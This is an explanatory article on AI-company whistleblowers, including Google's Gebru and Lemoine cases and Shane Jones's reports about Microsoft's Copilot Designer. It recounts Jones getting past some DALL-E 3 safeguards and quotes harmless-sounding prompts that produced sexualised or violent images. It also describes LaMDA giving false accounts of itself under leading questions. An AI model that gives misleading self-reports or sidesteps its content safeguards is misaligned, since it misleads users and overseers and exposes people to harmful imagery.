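# AI company insiders who raised concerns publicly, and what happened to them

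## Who counts as an insider, and what kinds of record the cases leave

AI companies hold most of the information about how their systems behave in testing, how well they guard those systems, and what they plan to build next. Since 2020, researchers, engineers and managers at these companies have taken concerns about such matters to regulators, legislators, courts and the public. Some resigned, some lost their jobs, and a few still work at the same companies. How much anyone can know about a case depends largely on the records it left, which may be a document, a transcript, a post, or only two accounts of the same dismissal.

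In March 2024 Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, that the company's image generator produced sexualised and otherwise harmful pictures in response to harmless requests. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) quotes one prompt from his letter, "car accident", which anyone with access to the tool could try.

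In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, resigned on the social platform X, accusing Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. He feared where the AI race would lead, but said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

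### Four acts under one word

Headlines called both men whistleblowers, and Jones used the word for himself. Scholars have never agreed on what it means. Most definitions cover questionable conduct as well as the plainly illegal, as Hersh (2023) notes in *Whistleblowers Heroes or Traitors*, but they differ on whether the speaker must belong to the organisation, on motive, and on whether a disclosure must be external and unauthorised. Social scientists still widely use a definition that Janet Near and Marcia Miceli proposed in 1985, which *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* quotes as "the disclosure by organizational members (former or current) of illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" to someone who may be able to act. Jones easily meets this definition, but Coxon meets it only if a lawful race between companies counts as immoral or illegitimate and readers of X count as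 people able to act. The same work also gives a rival definition, the release of non-public information outside normal channels as a moral protest. Even Jones may not meet that one, since the public could see what his image generator did.

An insider is a current or former employee, contractor or director of a company that develops AI systems. A whistleblower is an insider who discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. The word "danger" matters for AI, and the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International also includes "hazardous" activities in its definition, cited in *Whistleblowing in financial practice*. *Social Media as a Form of Virtual Whistleblowing* argues for a wider definition because customers, auditors and competitors also see wrongdoing and can now report it online. Statutes usually define whistleblowers more narrowly than newspapers do,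 so someone the press calls a whistleblower may have no legal protection.

The press uses the word for at least four different acts.

Legislators have mostly written protections for people who report breaches of law. TIME explained in June 2024 that such a person in US finance has federal protection and may receive a share of the fine, whereas advanced AI development had no specific laws, so there was little law to breach. In healthcare, wrongdoing under whistleblower legislation also covers threats to patient safety and failures to meet professional standards, according to *Structures and practices of whistleblowing in healthcare*, but such provisions presuppose standards that a whole profession recognises.

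Disclosing a secret is different, because the secret may involve nothing unlawful and whoever discloses it may well be breaking a contract. In August 2025 journalists obtained an internal Meta document of about 200 pages that permitted the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with minors. AIWI, an advocacy group for AI whistleblowers, records in its collection of cases that 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies after publication.

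An insider may also dissent from company policy. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, left OpenAI in May 2024, saying that its safety culture had taken a back seat to new products. That is a judgement about priorities, and people who saw the same facts could disagree with it.

Coxon warned about the whole industry. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly confirmed parts of what Coxon wrote, and that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow automated AI development. A warning of this kind can be made without breaking a confidence or identifying a culprit, but it gives a regulator nothing definite to investigate.

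### The channels, and what each one risks

A channel is the route a person uses to raise a concern. Insiders tend to start inside the company and go outside it when they get no result. All six named people in AIWI's collection tried internal channels first.

Telling a manager breaks no confidentiality agreement, but it identifies the employee to the people who decide on pay and dismissal. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018), which covered US employees in general, 44 percent of respondents said they had faced retaliation for reporting misconduct. A letter to the board bypasses managers but keeps the matter inside the company. An anonymous hotline, such as the one OpenAI had set up by June 2024, can lower the risk, but the employee has to trust the company not to try to identify the caller.

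Regulators and legislators have powers that a board may not want to use, but an insider who takes the risk of writing to them may never learn whether anybody acted. The FTC, for example, confirmed that it had received Jones's letter and declined to say anything further. A private talk with legislative staff brings little publicity, while sworn testimony at a public hearing puts the speaker's name and words on the permanent record. Deliberately lying under oath is also a crime.

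Insiders can also raise concerns in court without suing. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge for permission to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots (Fortune, 2025). Anyone who files such a brief faces a well-funded opponent whose lawyers will answer it. Someone who brings their own claim will probably also have to hand over private messages.

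An insider might instead go to an outside safety organisation such as METR, which tests AI companies' models. Its staff can understand a technical concern better than most officials, but they cannot compel a company to do anything. An employee who gives them internal material without permission may also breach a contract.

Insiders can speak to the press anonymously, but their employer may still be able to identify them. AIWI lists a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, email and documents. The team reportedly used it to compare leaked news stories with internal communications and find out which employees had seen the information. AIWI works from public sources and did not ask the companies to corroborate them. Insiders who post on social media don't need a journalist or an official, but nobody checks their claims before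 publication, and future employers will find the posts under the insiders' own names.

### Jobs, contracts and shares

Most of the people in these cases worked in the United States, where employment is at will by default. Either side may end a job at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid, so a company does not have to prove that a dismissal was fair. Retaliation means penalizing an employee for raising a concern. Where a law forbids it, the dispute is usually over pretext, a stated reason that hides the real one. The company says the employee leaked a document or broke a policy, the employee says others did the same and kept their jobs, and outsiders seldom see the records that would settle the question.

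A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee to share the company's non-public information, which covers much more than technical secrets. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, separates trade secrets, which a competitor could use to copy a system, from confidential information in general, which includes internal discussions and safety measures that give no competitive advantage. He wanted insiders to be able to raise concerns without having to trust the company to deal with them. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even criticism that reveals no confidential information.

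These contracts put pressure on employees because equity, in the form of shares or share-like units, often makes up most of a technology employee's compensation, as Business Insider notes. Vested equity is the part the employee has fully earned. Employees who resign normally lose the unvested part. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and because vesting took six, he gave up all of his equity. Threatening to take back vested equity is different, and an employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called it "egregious and unusual".

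Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take vested equity from departing staff who refused to sign. The agreements barred them from ever criticising the company, and even from acknowledging the agreement, according to a Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back any equity and that he had not known of the provision. Vox then published papers that he and other executives had signed. Gizmodo read them as a sign that he did know, though a signature does not prove that he had read the clause. On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units, and it released them from the non-disparagement terms except where the promise was mutual, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses*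 (2024). AIWI cites a forum post saying that over 500 people had been bound and that five were publicly confirmed as released. The second figure is weak evidence that the others remained bound, since people whom OpenAI had released had no duty to announce it. Still, we can infer very little about the views of employees who left before May 2024 from their silence.

Two weeks later, on 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections did not help them, because those protections concern illegal activity and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to drop non-disparagement terms for risk-related criticism; to set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent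 expert body; to tolerate open criticism that kept trade secrets safe; and not to punish people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. All four signatories then working at OpenAI withheld their names. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, objected that safety work depends on colleagues keeping each other's confidences, and he called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation". Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the group for offering hardly any specifics, but granted that the signatories' contracts might be the reason. Both points come up again in later cases. Insiders who give details risk breaking an agreement, but they have little else with which to persuade sceptics.

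### What to ask of a case, and how far to trust the answer

The cases can be compared by asking six questions about each. What did the insider disclose? Could outsiders check it? Through which channel did the insider raise the concern? What, if anything, did the company reply? What happened to the insider's job, money and career? What changed afterwards in the product, the company or the law?

The effect of a disclosure is easy to overstate, because a change that follows it may have had other causes. AIWI reports some company-level change in all six of its named cases. It also links Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 without signing the exit agreement, to later whistleblower legislation, but acknowledges that the direct link between his case and the legislation is unknown.

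The answers rest on records of very unequal strength. From the strongest to the weakest, they run roughly as follows:

1. Material that outsiders can check, such as a prompt that anyone can run or an internal document that the company admits is real. It can establish a fact regardless of the insider's motives. OpenAI's exit agreements belong here.
2. A court's findings, after a judge has heard both sides. These are rare. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety concerns at the carmaker Tesla, brought two cases and won both, AIWI notes, and he remains unemployed.
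3. Sworn testimony. The witness risks prosecution for lying, which makes invention less likely, but an honest witness can still be wrong or know only one team's work.
4. Court filings on which no judge has ruled. A complaint or a brief sets out one side's allegations, and the other side's answer does the same. A sworn declaration attached to a filing deserves the weight of testimony.
5. A resignation statement or other unsworn public criticism. It shows what a named person believed and, where he or she gave up money, that the belief was probably sincere. It does not show that the belief is correct. When a serving Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) rightly pointed out that such personal probabilities "are not measurements".
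6. A dismissal with two conflicting accounts. It shows that the job ended and that the parties disagree about why.

Anonymous accounts in the press are hard to place on this scale, because their value as evidence depends on what the journalist saw. A case can also move up the scale as more evidence becomes public. Former employees first described the exit agreements, and the documents themselves were published within days.

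### The cases nobody hears about

Known cases are a poor sample of all the concerns that employees at AI companies have raised. *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985) reports a survey of nearly 8,600 randomly selected employees of 15 organisations. Those who had observed wrongdoing were more likely to report it when the evidence was convincing and the wrongdoing serious, so doubtful and minor matters were more likely to go unreported. Even in the 2018 survey, which found a record-high rate of reporting, about three in ten of those who saw misconduct did not report it.

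Concerns that a manager fixes in a week never become news, so the public cases make internal channels look worse than they are. All six of AIWI's named insiders had tried those channels first, but that doesn't show how often the channels work. Quiet settlements make companies look better, because a possible case of retaliation goes uncounted when a company pays a dismissed employee and both sides agree to say nothing. No one knows which effect is larger.

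Compilers then select from the known cases. AIWI looked at more than 70 and published 22, six with named insiders and sixteen anonymous. Eleven of the sixteen anonymous cases involve OpenAI or xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Conduct at those two companies may be worse than elsewhere, their staff may talk to reporters more, or more reporters may be asking. The count alone doesn't show which. Similarly, a company with no known cases may have well-run internal channels, or just contracts that keep staff from speaking publicly.

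## Google's dismissals of Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Blake Lemoine, 2020 to 2022

Three people left Google between December 2020 and July 2022 after disputes over things they had written. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who jointly led the company's Ethical AI team, had worked on a research paper about the risks of large language models. Blake Lemoine, an engineer, had put together a transcript to persuade colleagues that a Google chatbot might be sentient, or capable of feeling. The paper and the transcript are now public, so readers can judge them for themselves. The reasons for the departures are harder to establish because much of the evidence comes from one side or the other.

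### What the paper argued

Gebru had already published research that embarrassed an employer. In February 2018, while she worked at Microsoft, she and Joy Buolamwini of MIT showed that services from IBM, Microsoft and others that guessed a person's gender from a photograph were nearly perfect for white men but highly inaccurate for Black women. According to Simonite's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021), Microsoft reacted calmly. A product manager questioned Gebru, and her laboratory put a newspaper report of the study on its homepage.

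Gebru joined Google in September 2018. Two years later she and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, began a paper on language models, programs that learn to predict words from huge collections of text. Mitchell, three other Google employees and one of Bender's students joined them. They used published findings, not new experiments, to argue that the field should stop treating larger models as the main route to progress.

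*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) begins with the rapid growth of language models. BERT, a Google model of 2019, had 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Switch-C, which Google researchers presented in 2021, had 1.57 trillion. This growth uses energy, and the paper cites an estimate that training one model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. The 284-tonne figure includes an automated search through many possible designs, so it is far from typical. Training a basic version of BERT a single time took roughly as much energy as a flight across the United States.

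Their second concern is the training text. OpenAI gathered the text for its GPT-2 model by following links from Reddit, where 67 percent of US users were men, and surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that only 8.8 to 15 percent were women or girls. Filtering can make the imbalance worse. The builders of one large collection discarded every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex, and so probably lost many pages by and for LGBTQ people. Once a collection is too large to document, nobody can trace a bias to its source. Bender and colleagues therefore want developers to collect only as much text as they can document.

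The paper's title comes from its third argument, that a language model learns which words go together but has no access to their meaning. Readers supply the meaning because they are used to text written by people. The authors call such a system, which works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means governed by chance). Mistaking its output for meaningful speech can do harm, as when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". Researchers still dispute whether the parrot description fits the far more capable models that came later, but the paper's points about energy and documentation don't depend on the answer.

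### The order to withdraw it

The paper had passed Google's internal review and been submitted to a conference when, in November 2020, Google executive Megan Kacholia told Gebru to retract it or remove the Google authors' names by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia also sent a list of the paper's faults to Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, and told him to read it to Gebru but not give it to her. Simonite reports, based on Gebru's notes, that the list described the paper's treatment as "casual" and its picture as too bleak, and included no specific changes. Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she could revise the paper.

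Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, gave the company's reasons in an email to staff, which Platformer published alongside one of Gebru's in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that Google required two weeks for review, that the authors had allowed one day, and that they had ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru wrote that she had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers and had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before she began. Dean had known of it since October. This doesn't contradict his point about the deadline, since people can know about a paper for months before anyone submits it for formal review.

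Outsiders can't fully check Dean's other complaint. The published version cites work on smaller and more efficient models, but it also cites material from January 2021, so the authors had clearly revised it since the autumn.

Still, his explanation fits badly with the choice that Google offered. If the paper was wrong, removing five names would have left the errors in print. The offer makes more sense if Google was worried about being associated with the argument. A company may refuse to put its name to work it thinks poor, but missing citations can normally be added, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper. Simonite could not establish who made the decision or why. Some of his interviewees suspected that Google was protecting a technology it hoped to sell, and others blamed a turf war with teams closer to its products. One colleague described Gebru's manner in internal arguments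 as "very far outside the norm".

The paper appeared in March 2021 under four names. Mitchell was listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", apparently a joke about Gebru's reply to Google, titled "Addressing Feedback from the Ether". The remaining authors wrote in the acknowledgements that an employer had required some of the original seven to remove their names.

### Resigned or fired

On 1 December 2020 Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she told Kacholia that she would take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave once she had made sure that her team could cope. Outsiders know this email only from descriptions. Simonite, Dean and the trade publication Data Center Dynamics give different accounts of the exact conditions, but all report that she proposed to leave later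 if Google refused them.

Gebru sent the second email to an internal list for women and their allies in Google Brain, the company's main AI laboratory. She accused Google of "silencing marginalized voices", told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody acted on them, and suggested seeking outside pressure, for instance from Congress. Dean told staff that she had urged them to stop work on diversity programmes. His description was broader than what she wrote, though she did dismiss the company's diversity targets and mentoring as pointless.

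Kacholia rejected the conditions the next day and wrote, "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects." She added that parts of the message to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Google cut off Gebru's email account while she was on holiday. Dean told staff that the company accepted her decision to resign. According to MIT Technology Review (2020), Gebru replied that Google had fired her and that she had only asked to discuss "a last date" when she got back. She told VentureBeat that she had never offered to resign.

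Gebru's denial is hard to reconcile with the descriptions of her first email, since she had told Google that she might leave. But she had tied her departure to a handover, and Google set a different date and gave her conduct as a reason, which it would not have needed to do if it were simply accepting a resignation. "Fired" is therefore a more accurate description than "resigned", even if Google could fairly say that she raised the subject first.

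### Mitchell's files

Mitchell believed that sexism and racism at Google had contributed to Gebru's dismissal. According to Simonite's sources inside Google, she wrote a script to search her company email for notes she had kept on incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her on 20 January 2021, saying she had set off a security system, and fired her on 19 February. It cited several breaches of its code of conduct and security policies, including "exfiltration of confidential, business-sensitive documents". Her lawyers said Google had fired her for raising concerns about race and gender equity.

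Both accounts could be true. An employee collecting evidence of discrimination may also copy confidential files, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against a critic than against others. An outsider can't judge whether the security breach was a pretext without knowing which files the script took and how Google had treated other managers who did the same. Such records can come out in a lawsuit, and Satrajit Chatterjee, another Google researcher, later sued the company over his dismissal.

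### What changed at Google

A petition in Gebru's support, quoted by Gizmodo, blamed her departure on "unprecedented research censorship". Within two days, more than 1,400 Google employees and about 1,900 others had signed it, and the totals later rose to 2,695 and 4,302. Most signatories probably knew little about the correspondence, so the totals show how much support she had but are weak evidence of who was right. Members of her team wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to demand an apology and her reinstatement, but Google did not take her back.

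Google made some concessions. Dean apologised for how he had handled Gebru's exit, and the company began to grade executives on workforce diversity and to hire more human resources staff, according to NDTV. The grading was close to what Gebru had asked for in her email to the list, where she complained that leaders had no incentive to hire women.

Gebru had wanted reviewers to identify themselves and explain their objections. Google instead required more input from lawyers and product teams on research projects about sensitive or commercial topics. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained to colleagues that company lawyers had toned down the problems described in another paper on language models and removed references to Google's own technology. He compared this to "Big Brother stepping in".

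Bengio left for Apple after 14 years of AI work at Google, and David Baker, a director with 16 years at the company, resigned in protest. Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Pichai, but no law changed. The conference that published the paper dropped Google as a sponsor, and the academic Luke Stark turned down a $60,000 grant. In May 2021 Dean admitted to a "reputational hit" among people who cared about AI ethics, and soon afterwards Google announced that language models would play a larger part in its search engine.

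After leaving Google, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in December 2021 so that researchers could study AI without depending on a technology company's money. Mitchell joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and testified before the US Senate in September 2024.

### Lemoine and LaMDA

Bender and colleagues had warned that fluent text could mislead researchers as well as the public, and most of Lemoine's critics saw him as an example.

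LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialog Applications, was a Google system for building chatbots. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* explains that it learned from a great deal of internet text to predict likely words, and that it rated candidate replies and gave the one with the highest score. Lemoine, who worked in Google's Responsible AI organisation, started talking to LaMDA in the autumn of 2021 to find out whether it produced discriminatory or hateful language, according to Nitasha Tiku's Washington Post article *The Google engineer who thinks the company’s AI has come to life*. He asked it about religion, among other things, because bias against particular faiths was one of the faults he had to look for, according to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient' thinks a chatbot* (2022).

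The answers persuaded Lemoine that LaMDA was sentient. He and a colleague wrote an internal document, *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, based on an "interview" with it from March 2022. The introduction is more cautious than the headlines that followed. In it, the two admitted that they could not settle the question and asked Google to take it seriously. Elsewhere Lemoine went further, arguing that researchers should ask for LaMDA's consent (Story, 2022, *The Curious Case of LaMDA, the AI that Claimed to Be Sentient*).

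In a blog post quoted by Dazed, Lemoine wrote of his managers: "They literally laughed in my face." He then reportedly brought in a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to congressional staff about what he saw as unethical conduct at Google. The company put him on paid leave. On 11 June 2022 the Washington Post published Tiku's article and Lemoine posted the interview online. Google dismissed him in July, reportedly for breaking its confidentiality rules.

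The newspaper article of 11 June already mentioned Lemoine's leave, so if he posted the transcript that day, the leave can't have followed its publication. Several accounts put these events in a different order, including *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* (Prater, 2022), which places the leave after the transcript's publication. Google had evidently acted on something earlier, and the public transcript could have contributed only to the dismissal.

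### Why the transcript cannot establish sentience

Lemoine's best-known question was whether LaMDA would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient. LaMDA replied that it wanted everyone to understand that it was a person. The question assumed what the interview was supposed to show. A system that continues a conversation plausibly will tend to accept the other speaker's assumptions, whether or not it feels anything. Lemoine later asked LaMDA to assume that some of its feelings were the same as a human's, and told it that the conversation was meant to convince engineers that it was a person. A fair test would also have included the opposite assumption, that LaMDA was an ordinary program with no feelings. If LaMDA had kept objecting to that across many conversations, the result would at least have been harder to dismiss.

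The editing further weakens the transcript. It reads as one conversation but was selected from nine, four that Lemoine held on 28 March and five that his colleague held on 30 March. In the internal document, Lemoine explained that they had cut the material for length, reordered some exchanges and reworded some prompts, including the question about letting people know that LaMDA was sentient. Where they had typed "continue" or "go on", they sometimes joined LaMDA's replies into one. In the published interview, *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, Lemoine (2022) told readers that he had combined several sessions and edited prompts, but his opening note did not mention the reordering. The public therefore knew less than his colleagues did about why the conversation seemed so coherent.

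Some of LaMDA's replies were also plainly false. It wrote that it enjoyed time with friends and family and meditated every day. It also wrote that its code contained variables that tracked its emotions, and Lemoine answered that nobody knew how to find them in a neural network. When he pointed out that it had described being in a classroom, it replied that it was trying to empathise. Within a few exchanges, it reported feeling lonely after days without company and then denied ever experiencing that kind of separation. If these reports about itself are unreliable, there is no good reason to single out its reports of fear and joy as true.

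Lemoine and his colleague also acknowledged in the internal document that LaMDA generated different personas, whose properties could vary from one conversation to the next. Even a reader who accepted everything in the transcript wouldn't know whether the whole system was supposed to be sentient or just the persona it had adopted for that conversation.

Google rejected the claim. KTVZ's *No, Google’s AI is not sentient* reports the company's position that the evidence did not support Lemoine's concerns, and its statement that a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed them. Google does not seem to have published the review, so outsiders cannot check its conclusion. Kahn (2022) found in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* that independent experts largely agreed with Google. In a post quoted in Popular Science's *Unpacking Google’s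 ‘sentient’ AI controversy*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, likened such systems to foreign Scrabble players who use English words to score points without knowing what they mean. His comparison explains how LaMDA could have talked about feelings without having any, but does not prove that LaMDA had none.

In Lemoine's defence, Google had no test for sentience either. He and his colleague cited the philosopher John Searle, who had told an audience at Google that the field was "pre-theoretic", meaning that it had no agreed framework for deciding such questions. They had also marked the edited prompts and linked the full conversations, so colleagues with access could check their work. The philosophers Curtis and Savulescu thought that a sentient LaMDA would be a milestone in human history, which is a reason to look carefully. These are good arguments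 for an investigation and against certainty that no machine of this kind could feel, but they are not evidence that LaMDA did.

### Whether Google treated him fairly

Lemoine was very probably wrong about LaMDA, but whether Google treated him well is a separate question. Google had asked him to look for problems in the system, and he took what he thought he had found to his superiors. He says they laughed, though his account is the only source for this. Employees who expect that reaction will keep their concerns to themselves, including ones that turn out to be correct.

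Lemoine's dismissal is easier to defend. He had headed the internal document "Privileged & Confidential, Need to Know", so he can't have thought Google regarded the conversations as public. An insider may sometimes be justified in breaking confidentiality if the danger is serious and the evidence is good. The wrong Lemoine alleged would have been grave, but his evidence was an edited conversation full of leading questions. Google had no comparable complaint about the Stochastic Parrots paper, which drew on published research. This is one reason its treatment of Gebru looks worse than its treatment of Lemoine.

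The dispute over LaMDA made Lemoine well known and led to interviews with Bloomberg and with Tucker Carlson on Fox News. After his dismissal he continued to comment on AI, including on the Mind Matters News podcast *A Chat with Blake Lemoine on Google and AI Sentience* (2023). In March 2023 he turned his attention to Microsoft's new chatbot and compared the experience to watching a train wreck in real time (Bove, 2023, *The fired Google engineer who thought its A.I. could be sentient says*). When Futurism interviewed him that year, he still believed that some AI systems were sentient.

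## Shane Jones's letters about Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones kept his job at Microsoft after he complained publicly about one of its products. His case left better evidence than the disputes at Google because he wrote dated letters, attached earlier ones to later ones, and described a fault that journalists could check for themselves.

Jones had worked at Microsoft for six years. TechTarget noted that the company has dedicated red teams, which attack its own systems to find faults. Jones wasn't on the Copilot staff and tested Microsoft's AI tools in his free time, as many other employees and outsiders do, according to OODA Loop's *Microsoft engineer warns company's AI tool creates violent, sexual images, ignores copyrights*. He started with DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model that turns written prompts into pictures. Microsoft, OpenAI's close partner, had built its image tool, Copilot Designer,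 on the same model.

### The closed case and the deleted post

At the start of December 2023, Jones found that he could get past some of DALL-E 3's safeguards to make it produce violent and disturbing pictures. He told his managers on 1 December, and they had him report it through Report It Now, Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. He got an answer the same day, which he later quoted in GeekWire's *Microsoft AI engineer says company thwarted attempt to expose DALL-E 3*. The responder wrote that the team monitored threats to Microsoft's network and user accounts, that the problem didn't seem to affect either, and that he should try OpenAI's website, then ended the message with "I am proceeding with case closure."

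This was reasonable if the system existed only to catch intruders. But Microsoft was offering the public images from the same model under its own name, so a fault in the model was Microsoft's problem as well as OpenAI's.

Jones sent the details through OpenAI's website on 9 December and heard nothing. On 14 December he published an open letter on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3 immediately. He argued that OpenAI should start by removing harmful material from the training data. He thought filters added afterwards were not enough, especially those that "rely on AI to monitor AI".

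Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board, so Jones told his managers what he had posted. His manager soon replied that the legal department demanded he delete the post and would email the reasons. Jones deleted it. He says the email never came, although he repeatedly asked for an explanation over the following month.

The evidence for the legal department's demand is Jones's own account, which Microsoft neither confirmed nor denied in its statements to GeekWire. In his later letter to Microsoft's board, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), Jones raised the possibility that the company had simply wanted to avoid bad press. He also complained that a company with a financial stake in DALL-E 3 had stopped him from addressing OpenAI's directors, who answered to a nonprofit charter that put humanity's interests first. He still didn't know whether Microsoft had passed on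 his letter to them. The conflict of interest was real, but "interference" may be too strong a word, since Jones does not mention any ban on writing to the directors privately.

### The January letter

In January 2024, fake explicit pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread online. The technology site 404 Media traced them to a Telegram group whose members commonly used Microsoft Designer, among other tools. On 30 January Jones wrote to Washington State's attorney general, Bob Ferguson, its senators, Patty Murray and Maria Cantwell, and one of its representatives, Adam Smith. He called the pictures an example of the abuse he had feared and accused Microsoft of trying to silence him. He asked them to look into the risks of image generators and how companies managed those risks. He also wanted the government to set up a system that employees could use to report AI risks without fear of retaliation.

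The Swift pictures made Jones's letter timely, but they do not show that the group used the weakness he had found. He claimed only that such weaknesses made abuse easier.

Microsoft and OpenAI both told GeekWire that they had investigated Jones's report and that his technique did not bypass their safety systems. Neither company published its tests, so outsiders cannot settle the question. Both accounts may be true, because a technique could get past one layer of protection and still be stopped by another. Jones wrote that he had got past "some of the guardrails", and OpenAI described several layers, including refusals of certain prompts and a filter on finished images.

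Microsoft's other, weaker defence was that it had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels" so that it could test Jones's concerns before he made them public. But he had used the internal system on 1 December, and Microsoft had closed his case within a day. Microsoft then added to its statement that it had encouraged him to go to OpenAI because his report concerned an OpenAI product, which matches the reply he quoted. It also said that a senior product leader had passed his feedback to OpenAI, which investigated "right away". That may be true, since OpenAI could have investigated without answering him.

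### What Copilot Designer drew

In December Jones had reported a way around the safeguards. By February he was mostly reporting what Copilot Designer drew when people typed in a few ordinary words, which was much easier to check.

On 14 February, Jones posted his examples on an internal Microsoft forum, where the post received more than 70,000 views. When he entered only "car accident", the tool drew a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of a car, and several women in lingerie sitting on cars or walking in front of them. The prompt "pro choice" often produced alarming pictures, which AIWI's *Shane Jones* describes as demons and monsters. Jones also asked for teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles, and the tool kept producing realistic images. He objected that Microsoft should have refused that request. He acknowledged that the tool caught most scenes of widespread gun violence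 and blood.

In its system card for DALL-E 3, a public report on the model's known risks dated 3 October 2023, OpenAI wrote that harmless prompts could occasionally lead to "suggestive or borderline racy content", especially in images of women. Jones quoted this passage and took it as proof that both companies had known about the sexualised images before release. It is good evidence that OpenAI knew, and Microsoft could hardly have missed a public report on a model it was using. However, the passage describes an early version of DALL-E 3, so it doesn't show how much of the problem remained in the version that the public used.

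As evidence, Jones sent Microsoft's board a link to more than 200 images he had made with Copilot Designer. They show that the tool could produce harmful images, but not how often it did, because he did not say how many harmless ones he got from the same prompts. A parent might reasonably feel differently about a tool that produces a harmful image once in ten attempts than about one that does so once in a thousand.

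Jones told O'Brien that ChatGPT used the same model but would not produce the same results, because OpenAI had added different safeguards. This made Microsoft's inaction harder to excuse, since a remedy evidently existed. It also weakened Jones's argument from December, because OpenAI had less reason to withdraw the model and retrain it if ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the problems.

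### The letters of 6 March 2024

Jones first asked Microsoft to take Copilot Designer off the market until it had better safeguards. When the company refused, he suggested instead that it add warnings to the product and change the Android app's age rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". By his account, Microsoft did neither. Microsoft had recently advertised Copilot during the Super Bowl with the line "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device."

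On 6 March, Jones wrote to the social and public policy committee of Microsoft's board. He asked for independent investigations of the legal department's demand and of the decision to keep marketing AI products without disclosing known risks. He also requested an independent review of how the company handled reports about AI.

The most useful part of Jones's letter to the board describes how Microsoft handled internal reports of problems with its AI. The Office of Responsible AI took reports through an email address that reached five employees. People who wrote to it got no tracking number, and Jones knew of no deadline for a reply. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that complaints about the product sent to that address were not forwarded to the product's managers. According to AIWI, a Microsoft spokesperson said the company had arranged meetings between Jones and its responsible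 AI staff, and Jones wrote that he had met senior managers. But meeting with one engineer does not replace a system that tracks each report until the fault is fixed.

On the same day, Jones wrote to Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission. He asked the FTC to help educate the public, particularly parents and teachers, about Copilot Designer's risks, and hoped it would work with companies on clearer warnings. He did not request a fine or a ban. The FTC was a suitable regulator because consumer protection officials can investigate a company that advertises a product as safe for children while knowing that it isn't, even without a special law on AI.

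Besides writing to the regulator, Jones gave CNBC both letters in advance, according to Newsio's copy of the broadcaster's story, *Microsoft engineer warns company's AI tool creates violent, sexual images, ignores copyrights* (2024). Journalists could then test his claims on the day he sent the letters.

Jones also spoke out early, when DALL-E 3 had been public for about five months. Axios' *Whistleblowers call out AI's flaws* (2024) observed that well-known technology whistleblowers such as Edward Snowden and Frances Haugen had mostly criticised mature systems already in wide use.

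### What journalists found and what Microsoft blocked

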